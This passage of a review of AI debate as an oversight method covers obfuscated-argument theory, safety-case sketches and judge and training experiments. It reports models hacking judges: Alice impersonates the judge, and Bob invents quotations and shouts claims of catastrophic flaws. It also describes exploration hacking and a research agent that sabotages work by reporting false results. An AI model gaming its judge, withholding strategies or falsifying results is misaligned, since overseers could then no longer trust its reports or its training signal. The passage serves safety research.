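Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are true. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than under the prover-estimator rules.

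They also proved that no protocol can do much better while human judgement remains a black box. They took a case in which Alice's claim is true and changed just enough human answers to make it false, choosing the answers that the judge is least likely to ask about. The two cases look identical until the judge asks about a changed answer. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the changes can always be chosen so that m questions find one with a probability of at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a judge who wants to be right 90% of the time in both cases needs at least 52 questions. This is true even if an honest Bob helps and the judge can see the whole argument, provided that the questions at the bottom are all different.

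Classical results on interactive proofs get around such limits by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement in this way. They leave open whether a weaker departure from the black box would help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

If an argument is robust, a second debater may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes proofs in which a single AI convinces the judge, provided that a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change it, the version with the fewest human checks needs on the order of 100, however long the computation is. This version protects against a dishonest AI only if that AI has limited computing power. All parties must also fix the computation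 in advance, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol Alice can divide her claims as the debate goes on. Earlier work had proved that no single-AI proof of this kind can cover every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

### How many honest arguments are stable?

The usefulness of the new rules depends on how often honest arguments are stable. If every step in a chain must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. Splitting the chain into stages doesn't help, because the values of ρ at each stage multiply. Halving a chain of 1,024 steps ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each split, for a total of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The random checks then take as much work as checking every step. Asking several people about each step protects against careless answers, but a flaw in any of the 1,024 steps can still break the chain.

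Mathematical proofs have this form, and so did many of the honest arguments in OpenAI's physics debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that every relevant problem falls into one of these two groups. A long causal argument about what a plan will do could fall into neither, because it can depend on every step and still be impossible to formalise.

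Barnes made a similar objection when prover-estimator debate came out in 2025. Barnes wrote that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in the 2020 post was how to accept the honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved its examples. Barnes saw more hope in finding that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or in a protocol that could use the debaters' quick ways of seeing which branch is wrong.

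In one reply, a defender of the protocol argued that most people who knew of the problem probably hadn't seen it as purely a matter of completeness, and that the result should change their minds considerably. In another, a defender agreed that the field needed experiments, because the studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. On the main point, the later lower bound supports Barnes. If every way of splitting an honest argument is fragile, new rules alone can't make checking it efficient.

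Irving, a co-author of both earlier protocols, seemed to agree in an interview with 80,000 Hours in mid-2026. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem," but added that a different protocol might still get around it. The October protocol came after this interview, but it accepts only the arguments that prover-estimator debate could already handle.

### From equilibrium to training

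*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the prover-estimator game in practice. It used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, with rewards based on the theory. The agents consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no information. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that Bob plays close to his best reply, but it suggests that ordinary training may not teach him to do so.

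Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy drops sharply, so stronger models might do better. But Lechner and colleagues found a case in which the obstacle was how a debater's performance was measured, not the debaters' ability. In their example, one question with two possible answers is repeated over many rounds. In the worst case Bob loses every round whatever he does, so if he is judged by his worst case, never objecting is as good as any other strategy. If he never objects, there is a one in four chance that Alice starts with a wrong answer, wins with it and never changes it. If his score instead counts only the rounds he could have won, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds are played.

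All three protocols measure the debaters' power in computing steps, but Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI's advantage over people will be mainly computational. Their example of learned knowledge is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such knowledge might suit the newer protocols better than mathematics does, because a pattern found in thousands of cases can hold even if a few of them contain errors. Alice would still face the difficulty Barnes described to Filan, that a model may not remember the cases it learned its rules from.

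### What a theorem could add to a safety case

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have worked out where such a theorem would fit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

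1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where both play their best strategies.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A theorem about a debate protocol could support the second claim, as long as human judgements are mostly right and the system can find stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. They note that this protocol gives no answer when stability fails, which is safe but not useful if it happens often.

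The first claim needs evidence from training. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, divides the work in the same way, using theory to show that the equilibrium is honest and experiments to show that training has reached it. A particular worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, Bob might never use a strong counterargument. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward drops. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

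The third and fourth claims depend mostly on how the company uses the system. A limit on the share of mistakes doesn't determine which mistakes the system makes. Pfau describes a model whose answers each look reasonable but, over many questions, steer researchers away from a line of work it could have identified.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system once it is built, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues do not present their own safety case as ready for use, and say that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument from it.

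## Whether debate brings judges and trained models closer to the truth

Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, and false arguments can be convincing. Critics therefore worry that it will produce better persuaders instead of more honest models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, showed how this can happen without an opponent, when a language model learns from its own verdicts on its answers and has no reference answers to check them against. Such training assumes that the verdicts depend on whether the answers are correct. Zhou found that this assumption fails, so the answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

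Supporters of debate reply that an opponent has a reason to expose false arguments, so true answers should be easier to defend. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring this by finding the most persuasive answer under a given set of rules and checking how accurate it is. Most experiments have instead measured whether a judge picks the right answer more often after a debate, which is easier to test.

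### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

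Parrish and colleagues began in 2022 with debates of one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let judges ask for more rounds but deducted points for each one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained its debaters and made each one defend the wrong answer half the time, as Radhakrishnan had done at Anthropic in 2023.

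| Study | Debaters and judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People in both roles | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues | Human judges, with human or GPT-4 debaters | Debate helped with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | Model debaters, with model or human judges | Model judges were right 76% of the time and people 88%, against 48% and 60% with only the question |
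| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Model debaters and weaker model judges | Without a hidden text, no consistent gain over the judge answering alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained model debaters and a model judge | Training debaters raised accuracy by 4 points; training consultants did not |

The gains were clearest when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. An honest debater can then often settle the question by quoting the right passage, and a judge who had read the text might not need the debate at all. Future AI systems may also reason better than their judges, and quoting a passage can't make up for that difference in ability.

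Arnesen and colleagues found another reason to doubt that refutation produced the gains. They had two consultants argue opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments, then showed both arguments to the judge. Accuracy was about 77%, close to that of debate. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively, or the judge wasn't learning anything from the refutations.

Human judges may also have brought knowledge that the models lacked. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment that seemed to support simple oversight methods and concluded that this knowledge had probably contributed to the experiment's success. This advantage will shrink as models learn more.

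### Judging when nothing is hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the wider topic that made the false statement more plausible to them. One such belief was that supersonic airliners had never existed.

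Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92), or from worse than the 50% expected from guessing to slightly better. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but 92 people guessing would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. An earlier study of disputed claims on subjects such as COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gain among people who started with higher accuracy.

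People's confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which people reported at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were right. A trainer using this filter would discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant drop. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already.

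They also instructed model judges to hold a false belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. This drop may not show how a model revises its own beliefs, because they told the judge both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on problems in coding, logic and mathematics. They showed the judge each problem with a proposed solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. In five of the eight combinations of models and subjects, debate helped the judge more than consultancy did, raising its accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In the coding and logic experiments, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. This is useful in training,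 because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This is a hypothesis based on five pairs of models. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

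Even the better judges often followed the critic. For the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference may be because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly approving the critic's verdict.

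Consultancy can also be a weak comparison. In mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, on a scale that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. Debate beat consultancy here because the consultant had misled the judge, which did just as well with no argument at all. A commenter also objected that a critic that is free to agree with the solution is closer to a grading assistant than to a debate opponent.

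### Training against a judge

Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the field was still far from its real goal of training models to be reliably truthful. A judge's accuracy on existing debates doesn't show what debaters will learn when that judge decides their rewards. They may learn judge hacking, winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

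Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses debate as a method of "amplified oversight", the company's term for using AI to help people supervise AI. In August 2026, its researchers reported the most detailed test so far of debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts determine another's rewards.

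Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, a copy of the same model, reads it and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Training changed the debaters but not the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her by checking her final answers against the known ones.

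Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with checked answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge alone, or about 45%.

Debate made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Alice learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers for much longer. This matters more than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

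Bob learned to hack the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

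In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they don't require Bob to be honest because only Alice's first answer matters after training. Bob can act like a lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. In practice, Bob wrote in capitals and told the judge that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this does not inspire confidence. They expect current models to judge the training of their successors, while people write the rules and audit the results.

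The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without an opponent, Alice hacked this judge even faster than the normal one. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer his critique helped more, bringing her accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and one critique. The arguments were poor, though. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied in capitals with accusations of her own. The extra round improved training, but these transcripts don't show careful refutation of falsehoods.

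In another test, the team trained Bob using the known answers. He learned to judge Alice's solutions accurately when they rewarded him for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may be partly because the judge must rule on the final answer alone. The answer may still be right even if Bob exposes a faulty step, so the judge may have to solve the problem independently, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

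Debate training also improved Alice's accuracy when she was instructed to give wrong answers. She gave them at first, but with training she reached about the same peak accuracy as without that instruction. This is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive during training may be much harder to correct than one that has only been instructed to.

### Whether the critic needs training

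Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who used less capable models and easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but judge hacking grew worse as training continued. The critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed with a solution at first and condemned it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer could still improve because a correct solution can be more likely to win than a wrong one even if the judge rejects most of both.

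In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment asked how much training the critic contributes. To imitate training, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then gave more weight to those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, when there was no critic, this selection made solutions more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this problem, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference.

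This seems to conflict with the DeepMind results, in which early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. The methods may explain the difference, because selection can only find tactics the model already uses occasionally, whereas long training can develop new ones that a fixed critic has never had to answer. Gould and colleagues used 28 questions for their main analysis and say they can't tell from their results whether training the critic is useful.

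### Errors that judges share

Trainers can reduce a judge's random mistakes by collecting more votes, but this doesn't work for systematic mistakes, and debaters can learn to steer a debate towards those. At the London Alignment Workshop 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit the judge's systematic biases. In Carro and colleagues' summary of later work by Voudouris and colleagues, such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

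Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When people voted separately after a debate and confident votes counted for more, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question afterwards did not raise accuracy further. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Juries of different models showed the opposite pattern, but their judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

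The researchers chose the statements that debaters had to defend in these experiments. They did not test debaters that choose their own claims, which could look for one that the whole jury gets wrong. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point in the institute's safety case sketch and discusses changes to debate that could partly reduce it.

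### Questions without answer keys and longer arguments

The DeepMind team used mathematics because they could check the final answers. Debate would be most useful for work such as open-ended research, where nobody has an answer key and the judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model's verdicts to measure progress on such tasks, but this would miss any errors that the model shares with the judge.

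The training debates were also short. Alice gave a solution, Bob replied in at most 150 words, and in some runs Alice then replied once. None of these debates was recursive. Arcadia Alignment wants to study rules that encourage debaters to split problems into subclaims. UK AISI has asked researchers to try the newer protocols that use probabilities, which Khan's and Kenton's 2024 experiments did not test.

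None of these judging and training experiments directly measured obfuscated arguments. A critic can read every line of a solution to a competition problem, but an obfuscated argument has too many steps for a critic to read them all. UK AISI says researchers still need to build a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments.
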